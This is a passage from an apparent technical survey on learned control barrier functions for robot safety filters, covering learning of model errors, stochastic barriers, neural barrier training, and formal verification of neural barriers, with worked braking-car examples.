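A margin pays for the model's error at every step. Learning the error instead lets the filter correct for it. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn only the part that matters to the barrier. If the true dynamics are f and g and the model's are f̂ and ĝ, then

ḣ = ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + b(x) + a(x)·u,

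with b = ∇h·(f − f̂) and a the corresponding term for g − ĝ. However many state variables the system has, b is one number and a has one entry per action component. For the worn car with k = 1.25, the model gives φ' = v + 1.25u and the truth is v + u, so the whole correction is −0.25u.

To collect training data, the procedure runs the controller, records h over time and differentiates it numerically. Neural networks then learn a and b from the difference between this derivative and the model's prediction. The corrected condition is still linear in the action, so the quadratic program stays as fast as before. A new controller visits new states, where the networks may be wrong, so the procedure alternates between running the current controller and refitting the networks on all data collected so far. It also blends the new controller with the old one and raises the new one's weight from episode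 to episode.

The method assumes that a barrier function valid for the model is also valid for the real system. This assumption fails for the exact barrier function when the brakes are worn. The car at d = 1.5 m and v = 2 m/s then has no action that keeps it safe, however well the networks learn the error.

Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a Segway that must not tip too far. In simulation, they changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% while the filter kept the original values. With the ordinary filter, h dropped below zero twice. After ten learning episodes, h stayed positive. On a real Segway with a limit on how fast it could tip, three episodes of data removed a violation that had occurred with the ordinary filter. These are single runs. The networks' remaining error takes the place of ε in the enlargement result, so better learning shrinks the possible violation,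 but a proof would need a bound on that error, which the networks don't have.

### Random dynamics

The errors discussed so far come from not knowing a fixed function, and more data reduce them. Some systems are also random. A walking humanoid given the same velocity command twice will move slightly differently each time, and more data cannot remove this variation. If the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee that the robot never leaves the region.

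One response is to impose the barrier condition on the average outcome:

E[h(x_{t+1})] ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_t).

This allows individual steps on which h falls below zero, so the designer also needs a bound on how likely that is. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use one that needs two numbers. The variance of the next h must be below σ², and h must never fall short of its expected value by more than b. With H = (1 − γ)^K·h(x₀) and λ = bH + Kσ², the probability of leaving the region within K steps is at most

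e^{H/b} · (Kσ²/λ)^{λ/b²}.

Take h = 1 m, σ = 0.05 m, b = 0.1 m and K = 10. The bound depends strongly on γ:

| γ per step | Bound on the probability of leaving within 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 17.5% |

The designer picks an acceptable risk for each window and solves for γ. The risks of successive windows add up. At 100 commands per second, a ten-step window lasts a tenth of a second, so a minute contains 600 windows, and a 1% bound on each gives no useful bound on the risk over the whole minute.

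SHIELD is a filter for the Unitree G1 humanoid that adjusts the velocity commands sent to a reinforcement-learning policy, without changing the policy, which moves the joints. Its model treats the robot as a point that moves at the commanded velocity plus a random disturbance. A generative neural network, trained on about six minutes of walking, predicts the distribution of the disturbance from the last four states and commands. The filter uses the average disturbance to correct the command and the spread to set a margin. For a barrier function h that curves downward, the average of h over the possible outcomes is lower than h at the average outcome, by at most half the curvature times the variance. As in the robust condition, only the variance in the direction of the obstacle matters.

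Yang and colleagues tested SHIELD with two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and their own. Depending on its setting, a plain barrier filter either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD the robot walked past without contact, and it also avoided pedestrians outdoors. Most of these hardware results are demonstrations without success rates. The theorem covers one obstacle, and it relies on a variance bound taken from the recorded data and a value of b taken from the longest measured step. It would not cover a disturbance unlike anything in the six minutes of recorded walking, such as a push.

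### Data from states the filter forbids

Where data are scarce, a robust filter has a large error bound and therefore a large margin, so it keeps the system away. The system then collects no data there, and the margin never shrinks. A tight margin is most useful near the edge of the safe region, where an untrained system should not go.

The problem disappears for errors that don't depend on location. The car's brakes behave the same whether or not a wall is ahead, and a filter never blocks braking, so a few full stops on an empty road are enough to measure the 1.6 m/s². For the same reason, Yang and colleagues record the humanoid's disturbances in a space without obstacles. But if the road is slippery only within a metre of the wall, tests on an empty road won't show it.

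Zhao and colleagues collected the data for their Safety Gym experiments without a safety filter. They trained an ordinary agent and kept its first million transitions, about 2.5 hours of running time. The near-zero violations with the filter therefore came after a phase in which violations were allowed, which is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real robot. Their proof guarantees a safe action at a state only if the dataset has a sample close to it, so the data must cover the whole state space. With four state variables, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of samples by 16.

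Data collected in advance can also miss the states that a trained policy visits. Kushwaha and Biron measured ρ on random motion, but the trained walker runs fast. All their settings looked safe after 150,000 training steps because the walker had not yet learned to move quickly. They recommend comparing the actual errors with ρ during training.

A third option is to expand the region gradually. Data from inside it reduce the uncertainty just beyond its edge, so the filter can permit a slightly larger region, where the system then collects more data. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 method that does this for quadrotors with Gaussian processes and barrier functions. The expansion depends on an assumption, expressed by the kernel or a Lipschitz constant, about how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next. For the car on the slippery floor, the designer would have to specify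 how sharply the grip can drop per metre. If the true drop is sharper, the error becomes apparent only when the car brakes.

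## Learning a barrier function with a neural network

Most of the filters so far start from a function that an engineer can write down, such as a stopping distance, but writing one gets harder as systems grow. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) explains that sum-of-squares methods, which search among polynomials, don't scale because low-degree polynomials may not fit complicated dynamics and high-degree ones have too many coefficients. With 16 state variables, a polynomial of degree 2 has 153 coefficients, one of degree 4 has 4,845, and one of degree 8 has more than 735,000. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is impractical beyond about five state variables.

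Hand-designed functions can also fail when actuators have limits. The safety index with n = 1 works for the braking car only because the car has a top speed. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So et al., 2023) shows that without a top speed, the only valid function of this form forbids any approach.

A neural network can represent complicated functions of many variables, so researchers train one to serve as h. This is a neural barrier.

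### The training loss

The training data are states labelled safe or unsafe, and transitions from one state to the next. With λ for the rate in the barrier condition and ε for a small positive margin, the standard loss adds three averages:

- over safe states, max(0, ε − h(x))
- over unsafe states, max(0, ε + h(x))
- over transitions, max(0, ε − ḣ − λh).

The first term pushes h above zero in allowed states, and the second pushes it below zero in forbidden ones. The third adds a penalty when h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. *SABLAS* and many later methods replace ḣ with the change in h over one time step. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) applies its barrier to a compressed version of the robot's state, and sets ε = 1 in the first two terms so that the wide margin absorbs compression errors.

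Without the third term, the network would only learn to tell safe states from unsafe ones. For the braking car, h = d − 0.5, which depends only on distance, does that perfectly. But at d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, h is 0.5 and falls at 2 per second whatever the car does, so with λ = 1 the third term is 1.5 plus ε. To reduce it, the network has to make h depend on speed.

The third term also depends on the action taken in each transition. At d = 2.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, the spare distance d − 0.5 − v²/4 satisfies the condition under full braking. If the driver in the recorded data was accelerating at 1 m/s², the term is 0.81 + ε, even though the function is correct. Training methods therefore need transitions from a cautious controller, or they must train the controller at the same time.

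### What zero loss leaves open

A loss of zero on sampled states doesn't make h a valid barrier function. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) first defines a loss using the worst state in each set. If that loss is zero, h is valid. Finding the worst state takes too much computation, so the paper uses the average over sampled states instead. Its formula sets negative values to zero only after averaging, so states that meet a condition can cancel out violations. For example, two safe states with h = 3 and h = −1 average to 1 and give no penalty, although h shouldn't be negative at a safe state. Qin and colleagues set negative values to zero for each sample separately, so zero loss means that every sample passes, but states between the samples can still fail.

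*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a way to monitor a barrier's value while the system runs, since a barrier trained with such penalties may be invalid. However, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that zero loss gives a valid certificate for networks whose output can change in only one direction as an input grows.

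A function can also pass the test when its protected region is empty. This can happen when the loss lacks the first term, as So and colleagues warn. Suppose a state x drifts toward zero with ẋ = −x, and h = −x² − 0.01, which is negative everywhere. With λ = 1, ḣ + h = x² − 0.01, which is negative only within 0.1 of the origin. If no sample falls there, the second and third terms can both be zero.

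The first term prevents this, but it requires choosing which states to label safe. Labelling every allowed state safe would include states from which the car can't avoid a forbidden state. If h is positive at d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, the barrier condition keeps it positive, but 0.3 seconds later the car is in a forbidden state where h must be negative. No function satisfies all three terms, so training produces one that violates some of them. Labelling too few states safe gives a valid but needlessly small region. So and colleagues found that earlier work labelled the starting states safe, simulated a controller for a fixed number of steps to find safe states, or didn't explain where the safe states came from. The largest correct choice is the exact region from reachability analysis, but having that region would make training a network unnecessary.

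### Training the barrier and the policy together

Jin and colleagues train a barrier and a policy together on one loss, along with a third network whose output must decrease along every path until the system reaches its goal. The third network is similar to a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system settles at a resting point. Some earlier methods learned the barrier as a classifier and computed the controller afterwards. Jin and colleagues object that such a barrier may no longer be valid once the controller is in place.

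Jin and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a vehicle following a path and a drone flying in a vertical plane. Without the barrier, the pendulum reached its goal by passing through the unsafe region, and four of the five cart-pole trajectories shown also entered it. With all three networks, the plotted trajectories reached the goal and avoided the unsafe region. To check the result, they tested slightly tightened conditions at 500 points per set. For the drone, which has six state variables, that is equivalent to a grid with fewer than three points along each variable, so the evidence is mostly the plotted trajectories.

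The training data are 500 random states from each set, and the method computes ḣ from the equations of motion. Training doesn't require running a physical system, so it causes no violations.

Qin and colleagues extended joint training to black-box dynamics. Training the policy through the third term of the loss requires the derivative of the next state with respect to the action. Recorded transitions give the term's correct value but not this derivative. A learned model gives the derivative, but its errors make the value wrong. Qin and colleagues add the difference between the real and predicted next states to the model's prediction, and treat that difference as a constant when differentiating. The value then comes from the recorded transition and the derivative from the model.

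The car's worn brakes deliver 80% of the commanded deceleration, and h = d − 0.5 − v. At d = 1.5 m and v = 1 m/s, h is zero. If the policy commands braking at 1 m/s², the old model predicts that h stays constant, so the loss under that model is zero and the policy learns nothing. On the real car, h falls at 0.2 per second. The combined loss is therefore 0.2, and the model's derivative has the right sign, so training pushes the policy to brake harder. The policy can then learn to command 1.25 m/s², which produces the necessary 1 m/s². The model's derivative is 25% too large, but this affects only the size of the training steps.

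In simulations of a drone among 1,024 others in a city and a ship among 32 others in a valley, the method achieved nearly 100% safety and task completion. It used about a tenth of the data that three standard safe reinforcement-learning algorithms needed. Training isn't safe, because the method repeatedly runs the unfinished controller to collect new data.

Later methods also learn to predict the system's motion. In *BarrierFormer* (2026), one network predicts several steps ahead, and the loss penalizes barrier violations along the predicted path. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that the system leaves the learned region. That bound applies to the real safety limits only if the learned region lies within them, which training encourages but doesn't ensure.

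### CRABS and growing a certified region

CRABS attempts to avoid violations during training as well. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, start from a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and they have no model of the dynamics. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy collects data, with random variation in its actions.
2. Five networks learn to predict the next state from all data so far.
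3. A barrier network learns to certify the current policy.
4. The policy trains for higher reward, under the constraint that the barrier still certifies it.

The barrier must be positive at the start and negative in every unsafe state. From every state where it is nonnegative, it must also be nonnegative at the next state that each of the five networks predicts. The first two requirements hold by construction, through the form

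h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

Here f is the trained network, s₀ is the starting state, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. B is a hand-written function that is about zero in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At s₀, h is 1 − log 2, about 0.31. In an unsafe state, h is below 1 − 1 = 0. In the implementation, however, the printed formula for B is zero at the limit and reaches 1 only when the state exceeds the limit by 1%, so h can be positive in a thin strip of unsafe states.

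Training enforces the third requirement by searching for counterexamples. The algorithm keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them, with some randomness, toward states in the region where the predicted next value of h is lowest. The barrier network then trains on these states. This *adversarial* training focuses on the worst cases, which an average over random samples could hide. An extra term penalizes h for being lower than in the previous round, which encourages the region to grow.

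During data collection, the algorithm samples 100 variations of the policy's action and uses one that passes the barrier check. If none passes, it uses the certified policy's own action. Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks, three of which reward the agent for approaching the safety limit:

| Task | Safety limit | Reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | pole within 86° of vertical | keeping the pole vertical |
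| Tilt | pole within 86° of vertical | holding the pole at 24°, the steepest angle it can balance |
| Move | pole within 11°, cart within 0.9 of centre | moving the cart away from the centre |
| Swing | pole within 86°, cart within 0.9 of centre | swinging the pole widely |

CRABS had no safety violations in four runs on each task. The four baselines had many, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the simple pendulum and several hundred on the other tasks. SAC, which has no barrier, earned the highest final reward on Move and Swing. CRABS earned reasonable rewards on all four tasks and learned faster at the beginning. A version with a fixed, hand-written barrier earned little reward and had many violations.

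The count of zero violations excludes the preparation. Luo and Ma obtained the initial safe policy by running SAC without a safeguard for 100,000 steps and choosing the first saved policy that was safe. For Move and Swing, they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories. CRABS therefore suits systems for which a safe controller already exists. It provides no formal guarantee, because the search can miss counterexamples and agreement among the five networks doesn't bound their error. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma expect the dynamics model to be the main obstacle in larger systems. One run of Swing took about 60 hours on one graphics card, including 33 hours for the barrier.

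### The worst future value of a policy

So and colleagues avoid labelling safe states by computing the barrier from a policy. Let c(x) be the margin to the safety limit, negative when the limit is broken, and let π be any policy. Define

h(x) = the smallest value of c along the path that π follows from x.

A barrier built from an evasive manoeuvre is a special case, but here π can be an ordinary controller.

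h is a valid barrier function. The path includes its starting point, so h(x) is at most c(x) and is negative in every forbidden state. As the system follows π, the remaining path loses states and gains none, so the smallest margin on it can't decrease. Hence ḣ ≥ 0 under π, which satisfies the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0. The actuators can always deliver the action π chooses, so every state in the region has a permitted action. Such a function therefore respects action limits without any extra design.

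A poor policy still gives a small region. If the car's policy is to coast, h is negative whenever the car is approaching the wall. To enlarge the region, So and colleagues filter the policy with the learned barrier, learn a new barrier from the filtered policy, and repeat. The theory guarantees only that the region doesn't shrink, but in their simulations it grew quickly. For a point mass like the braking car, the region nearly covered the largest control-invariant set after two rounds.

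The method simulates runs of the policy and stores each run's starting state, smallest margin within a fixed time, and final state as training data. The network learns to output the smaller of that margin and its own estimate at the final state. A network that outputs a large negative constant everywhere also satisfies this rule, so training begins with a discount that excludes constants and gradually removes the discount.

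The largest simulation was of an F-16 with 16 state variables, flown by a hostile controller that dived toward the ground. The learned barrier protected a much larger share of the plotted states than the baselines. With two quadcopters that had to stay in radio range and avoid a moving obstacle, the method left 90% fewer unsafe states than the next best method. The method also ran on two real drones with a walking robot as the obstacle.

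Training isn't safe, since the initial policy for the quadcopters did not account for any constraints, but it can be done in a simulator. The filter also needs an accurate model. So and colleagues stress that the proof applies to the exact h, not the network's approximation of it.

*VertexCBF* (2026) trains the network to predict the best achievable future margin instead of the margin under one policy. The network outputs c(x) minus a nonnegative number, so its safe region can't include a forbidden state. Part of the training data comes from a search over sequences of extreme actions, which for the car are full braking and full acceleration.

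### Value functions as barriers

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a barrier. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the agent a reward of 1 for every step until a violation, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The optimal value function V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from a state. With discount factor γ, V* is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent can stay safe forever, and at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) if a violation is unavoidable within H steps.

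For the car with γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a state from which it can stop in time has value 100. At d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, full braking delays the violation until the third step, so the state has value 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Where a violation is unavoidable, it happens within 10 steps, so no such state has a value above 9.6. Any threshold R above 9.6 and up to 100 separates the two groups, and h = V* − R is a valid barrier function. Wherever h ≥ 0, the agent can stay safe forever, so one of its available actions leads to another state with value 100. V* accounts for the action limits, so the barrier respects them.

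A learned value function V only approximates V*, but the argument still works if the error at every state is below half the gap between the two groups. For the car, half the gap is about 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. This tolerance shrinks as violations lag further behind the fatal mistake, and with a lag of 500 steps it is 0.33.

Tan and colleagues trained value networks for CartPole. They measured *validity*, the share of sampled states that satisfy the barrier conditions, and *coverage*, the share with h ≥ 0. A plain network produced a policy that balanced the pole for 493 of 500 steps on average, but the network's validity was 48%. When the network filtered random actions, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps. Limiting the output to the range of the optimal value function V* raised validity to 75%. Adding a loss that sets V to zero on sampled unsafe states raised it to about 100%. This loss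 helps because episodes end at the first violation, so the agent never visits most unsafe states. Even the best network did not prevent every violation.

This method needs neither a model nor control-affine dynamics, but an agent learning from scratch will commit many violations. Tan and colleagues also trained on existing recordings of three simulated walking robots, which requires no new violations. For two of the three robots, recordings of random actions gave the best filters, better than those from recordings of experts. The filters were tested on random actions, and the expert recordings contain few of the states these actions lead to.

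### Scoring actions instead of states

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* learns a barrier Q_B(x, u) that depends on both state and action, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state at run time. Q_B uses the sign convention of a safety index, so the filter permits an action if Q_B ≤ 0. Every state in the protected region must have a permitted action, and every permitted action must keep the system in the region.

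Its closest relative is the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which scores an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With φ0 > 0 in forbidden states, the state-action barrier satisfies

Q_B(x, u) = max{φ0(x), min over u' of Q_B(x', u')},

where x' is the next state and u' the next action. The sum of rewards has become a maximum, since one violation is enough to make a path unsafe. For the car at d = 1.5 m and v = 1.9 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, accelerating at 1 m/s² scores about +0.2, the distance by which the car could then no longer stop in time. Full braking scores about −0.1.

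Standard Q-learning methods can learn Q_B from recorded transitions. The equation for Q_B has several solutions, and the smallest gives the largest protected region, so the loss includes a term that pushes Q_B down. Learning errors have no known bound because the equation has no discount factor to shrink them.

A second approach learns from an expert controller that keeps the system safe from some starting states. The researchers run the expert and label a trajectory safe if it respects the limits and reaches a known safe end state. They prove that the filter is safe if the learned functions miss their conditions by at most ε, training tightens the limits by at least 2ε/(1 − β), and the filter relaxes its own constraint by a related amount. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the expert must move away from the edge of the safe region. In their experiment, ε was 0.083 and β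 was 0.1, which required tightening the limits by at least 0.18, and they used 0.2. With β = 0.9, the minimum would be 1.66. Because ε comes from the training samples, the proof covers the rest of the state space only with a statistical argument.

They compared a filter learned with Q-learning to one that combined a learned model with a learned state barrier. A simulated vehicle started from 141 states that both filters considered safe, among four round obstacles. The table gives the share of trajectories without violations:

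| Controller | No filter | Learned model and barrier | State-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field without obstacle avoidance | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Potential field with obstacle avoidance | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, no safety penalty | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, safety penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the model and the barrier adding up. The filter took about 2.5 milliseconds per decision, and it succeeded even though its variant has no error bound. It was trained on a million randomly chosen states and actions, some outside the safety limits, so collecting this data on a real vehicle would violate those limits. The network also has to cover all combinations of states and actions, which takes more data than learning a barrier on states alone.

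*Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares *SABLAS* with a simpler method, which trains a network to output a flat boundary between safe and unsafe actions for each state. The simpler method needs no model either, but a flat boundary can rule out many safe actions if the true boundary is curved.

### Learning from recordings

When new experiments are too dangerous or expensive, the barrier has to be learned from existing data. But a filter changes the system's actions, which can lead to states that the data may not contain. Repeatedly running the filter and retraining it would fix this, but some of those runs would be unsafe.

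One solution is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, the in-distribution barrier function, which needs only safe recordings. The method trains a policy to imitate the recordings, then samples random actions and labels the resulting state unsafe if the policy would rarely choose that action. This can rule out harmless actions. If the recorded driver always braked gently, the filter may learn to avoid the states that follow full braking, even in an emergency.

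Tabbara and Sibai train on recorded safe and unsafe trajectories and use a milder penalty. At each safe state, a learned model predicts where several random actions would lead, and training lowers h at the predicted state where h is highest. The penalty doesn't raise h at the recorded next state, so the ordinary loss terms still determine its value on the data. Another term requires actions that led to unsafe states to violate the barrier condition.

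The filter was tested on navigation around an obstacle, with either coordinates or camera-like images as input, and on two simulated robots with speed limits. It kept the system safe and in familiar states more reliably than three baselines, with little effect on the task. Training the filter causes no new safety violations, but the recordings it learns from must already contain some.

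## Checking that a learned barrier is valid

Training lowers a loss on sampled states and leaves open whether the barrier conditions hold everywhere else. To prove that a network h is a valid barrier, an engineer must establish two statements about a continuous set of states:

1. Every state with h(x) ≥ 0 lies inside the safe set.
2. At every state with h(x) = 0, some available action u gives ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ 0.

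The second statement is Nagumo's condition for a system where the action can be chosen. A filter with a fixed α also needs an action u that satisfies ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h) at states inside the region, so some verifiers check this stronger condition wherever h ≥ 0.

The choice of action is easy to handle, because the verifier only has to compare the extreme actions, which are u = −2 and u = 2 for the braking car. The product of the network's gradient and the dynamics is harder to check, because both factors are usually nonlinear functions of the state and the product has to stay large enough at infinitely many states. The usual networks are not polynomials, so sum-of-squares proofs don't apply directly.

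### A barrier that passes at every grid point

Suppose training returns this function for the braking car, at closing speeds from 0 to 2 m/s:

h = d − 0.5 − v + 6·max(0, v − 1.55) − 12·max(0, v − 1.75) + 6·max(0, v − 1.95).

The part d − 0.5 − v is the safety index with k = 1 and its sign reversed, which is a valid barrier. The other three terms are ReLU neurons, the most common kind, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Together they add a spike 1.2 high at 1.75 m/s. An engineer checks the function at every multiple of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. At the edge of the region, where h = 0, the values are:

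| Closing speed (m/s) | Edge of the region (m) | Smallest distance that is not doomed (m) | Actions that keep h from falling (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.06 | −1.5 or lower |
| 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.14 | 0.32 or higher |
| 1.7 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.34 or higher |
| **1.75 (not on the grid)** | **1.05** | **1.27** | **none** |
| 1.8 | 1.40 | 1.31 | −0.26 or lower |
| 1.9 | 2.10 | 1.40 | −0.27 or lower |

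Every grid point passes the check, but at 1.75 m/s the region includes states from which a safety violation is unavoidable. No action keeps the car in the region, because the distance shrinks at 1.75 m/s and any change of speed moves the car off the top of the spike, which lowers h even faster.

The filter drives the car toward the speed at which the condition fails. At d = 1.5 m and v = 1.7 m/s, with α(h) = h, it permits only accelerations of 0.3 m/s² or more, so it overrides a policy that would brake. Just above 1.75 m/s it requires braking. The car's speed therefore stays near 1.75 m/s, and the car leaves the region 1.05 m from the wall. Even with full braking from there, it stops 0.28 m from the wall. A finer grid would miss the problem unless it included exactly 1.75 m/s, because the condition fails only at that speed.

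### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

One way to check every state is to search for a counterexample using a solver for formulas over the real numbers. A counterexample is a state with h ≥ 0 that either lies outside the safe set or has no action that satisfies the condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid.

These solvers handle only small networks. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues timed two of them, dReal and Z3, on a system with two state variables and no control input (*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, 2023). dReal took 0.4 seconds for a barrier with 20 hidden neurons and 1.3 seconds for one with 32, but didn't finish within three hours for one with 64. Z3 didn't finish within three hours on any network with a single hidden layer.

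Engineers often simplify the search by fixing one controller, which can cause the solver to reject a valid barrier. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, dReal rejected a barrier at a state where the nominal controller made h fall at 1.30 per second. A control input of zero would have made h rise slightly, so the barrier was valid at that state, and a filter would have corrected the controller.

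### Exact verification of ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, h is a linear function of the state with a constant gradient. Zhang and colleagues use this to verify the barrier one piece at a time:

1. They divide the state space into small cubes and compute bounds on h in each. They keep only the cubes where h could be zero.
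2. In each remaining cube, they list the on–off patterns that could occur, and use linear programs to find those whose pieces actually meet the boundary h = 0.
3. For each of these pieces, they search for a counterexample with a nonlinear program, in which ∇h is now a constant.
4. They repeat the search where pieces meet.

The last step is necessary because Nagumo's condition in its usual form uses the gradient of h, which jumps at such a kink. There, the verifier has to find an action that keeps the motion on one adjoining piece without decreasing h on that piece. At the tip of the car's spike, the piece below 1.75 m/s requires u ≥ 0.35 to keep h from falling but u ≤ 0 to stay on the piece. The piece above requires u ≤ −0.25 and u ≥ 0 for the same reasons. No action satisfies either pair, so the verifier reports a counterexample.

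Kinks can make a barrier invalid even when actions have no limits. Zhang and colleagues give the example x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂ with h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. On each of the four flat pieces of h, some action keeps h from falling. But at the corner (0, 1), x₂ grows at 5 per second whatever u is, so the system leaves the region where h ≥ 0.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Pieces on the boundary | Time to verify | dReal |
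|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (no control input) | 2 | one of 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux (no control input) | 2 | two of 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft and tree | 3 | two of 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | over 6 h |
| High-order benchmark | 8 | one of 16 | 37 | 35 s | over 3 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | layers of 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | not applicable |

The eight-variable system was quick to verify only because its network was tiny. The spacecraft's linear equations of motion also simplify the check on each piece.

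Verification time depends on the number of pieces, so *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains the barrier to have fewer. It adds a loss term penalizing differences between the on–off patterns of similar states near the boundary. For a spacecraft barrier with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the region. The verifier starts from one boundary piece and finds its neighbours by switching one neuron at a time. It also tries quick sufficient tests before solving the full nonlinear problem. On the eight-variable system with four layers of 16 neurons, it took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method didn't finish within three hours. On the spacecraft, it took 60 seconds instead of 299.

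### Linear bound propagation

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, have no linear pieces to enumerate. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, instead trap every nonlinear part between two linear functions that are valid throughout a small region of the state space:

1. **The network.** Over a limited range of inputs, each neuron's output lies between two straight lines. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives linear bounds on h.
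2. **Its gradient.** By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. The method bounds the derivative of each activation function in the same way and combines the layers.
3. **The dynamics.** A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f and g, with a bound on the remainder.
4. **The products.** If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. The right side is linear in x and y.

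The result is a linear lower bound on the barrier condition, which the method needs to evaluate only at the region's corners. If the bound is nonnegative there, the condition holds throughout the region. If the corresponding upper bound proves a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the region along its longest edge and checks each half. The gap in the last step is (x − a)(y − b), so halving both ranges cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

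Linear bounds are tighter than plain intervals because they retain the dependence on the state. For example, under full braking, the car's spare distance, d − 0.5 − v²/4, changes at a rate of −v from the shrinking distance plus v from the falling speed, which is exactly zero. For speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, interval arithmetic puts the first term between −2 and −1 and the second between 1 and 2, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −1. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of v, so the terms cancel.

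Vertovec and colleagues verified neural network barriers with tanh activations for six systems with two to four state variables. On two of the systems, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two others. One of these had a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which the new method verified in 145 seconds. The slowest case took 36 minutes and used about three million regions. All of this ran on a consumer graphics card.

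Vertovec and colleagues also provide bounds for ReLU, but they define a barrier as continuously differentiable, which a ReLU network is not. This matters for the car's spike because the ReLU bounds treat a neuron as fully on or fully off if its input range only touches zero. If a split fell at exactly 1.75 m/s, both sides could pass and the method would miss the kink between them.

General-purpose tools now do much of this checking. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes the bounds once, and splits the state space into boxes only if neither step settles the question. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, and it returns "unknown" if time runs out. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds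 Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops similar bounds for ReLU barriers, and *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the gradient bounds for activation functions such as tanh.

Splitting still scales badly with the number of state variables. Halving a region along every variable gives 16 parts with four variables, 4,096 with twelve, and about 3 × 10¹⁷ with the 58 positions and velocities of a humanoid's 29 joints. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same splitting strategy for functions that prove stability, and calls its rapid growth with dimension an open problem.

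### Feeding counterexamples back into training

A failed check produces a specific bad state that can be added to the training data. In SEEV, an inner loop trains the network on the current samples, and an outer loop verifies it and adds any counterexamples to the samples. For the car, the verifier would return d = 1.05 m, v = 1.75 m/s, and further training would flatten the spike. But the new network could have a spike at another speed, so the loop is not guaranteed to end.

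*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller et al., 2026) removes the separate verification step by using a training loss based on bounds over whole sets instead of values at sampled points. The loss penalizes the worst value the network could take anywhere in the unsafe set or among the starting states. For the third condition, the method covers the boundary of the region with small sets and penalizes the worst possible rate of change on each. Since the bounds hold for every state in a set, a loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid.

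The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which had two to nine state variables, from each of ten random initial networks. On an eight-variable linear system it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds on average and succeeded in 80% of runs. FOSSIL was faster on some smaller systems, in one case taking 0.1 seconds when the new method took 19. The networks were very small, and none of the systems had a control input, so the method certifies a system whose controller is already fixed and does not have to determine whether a safe action exists.

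### Guarantees from samples

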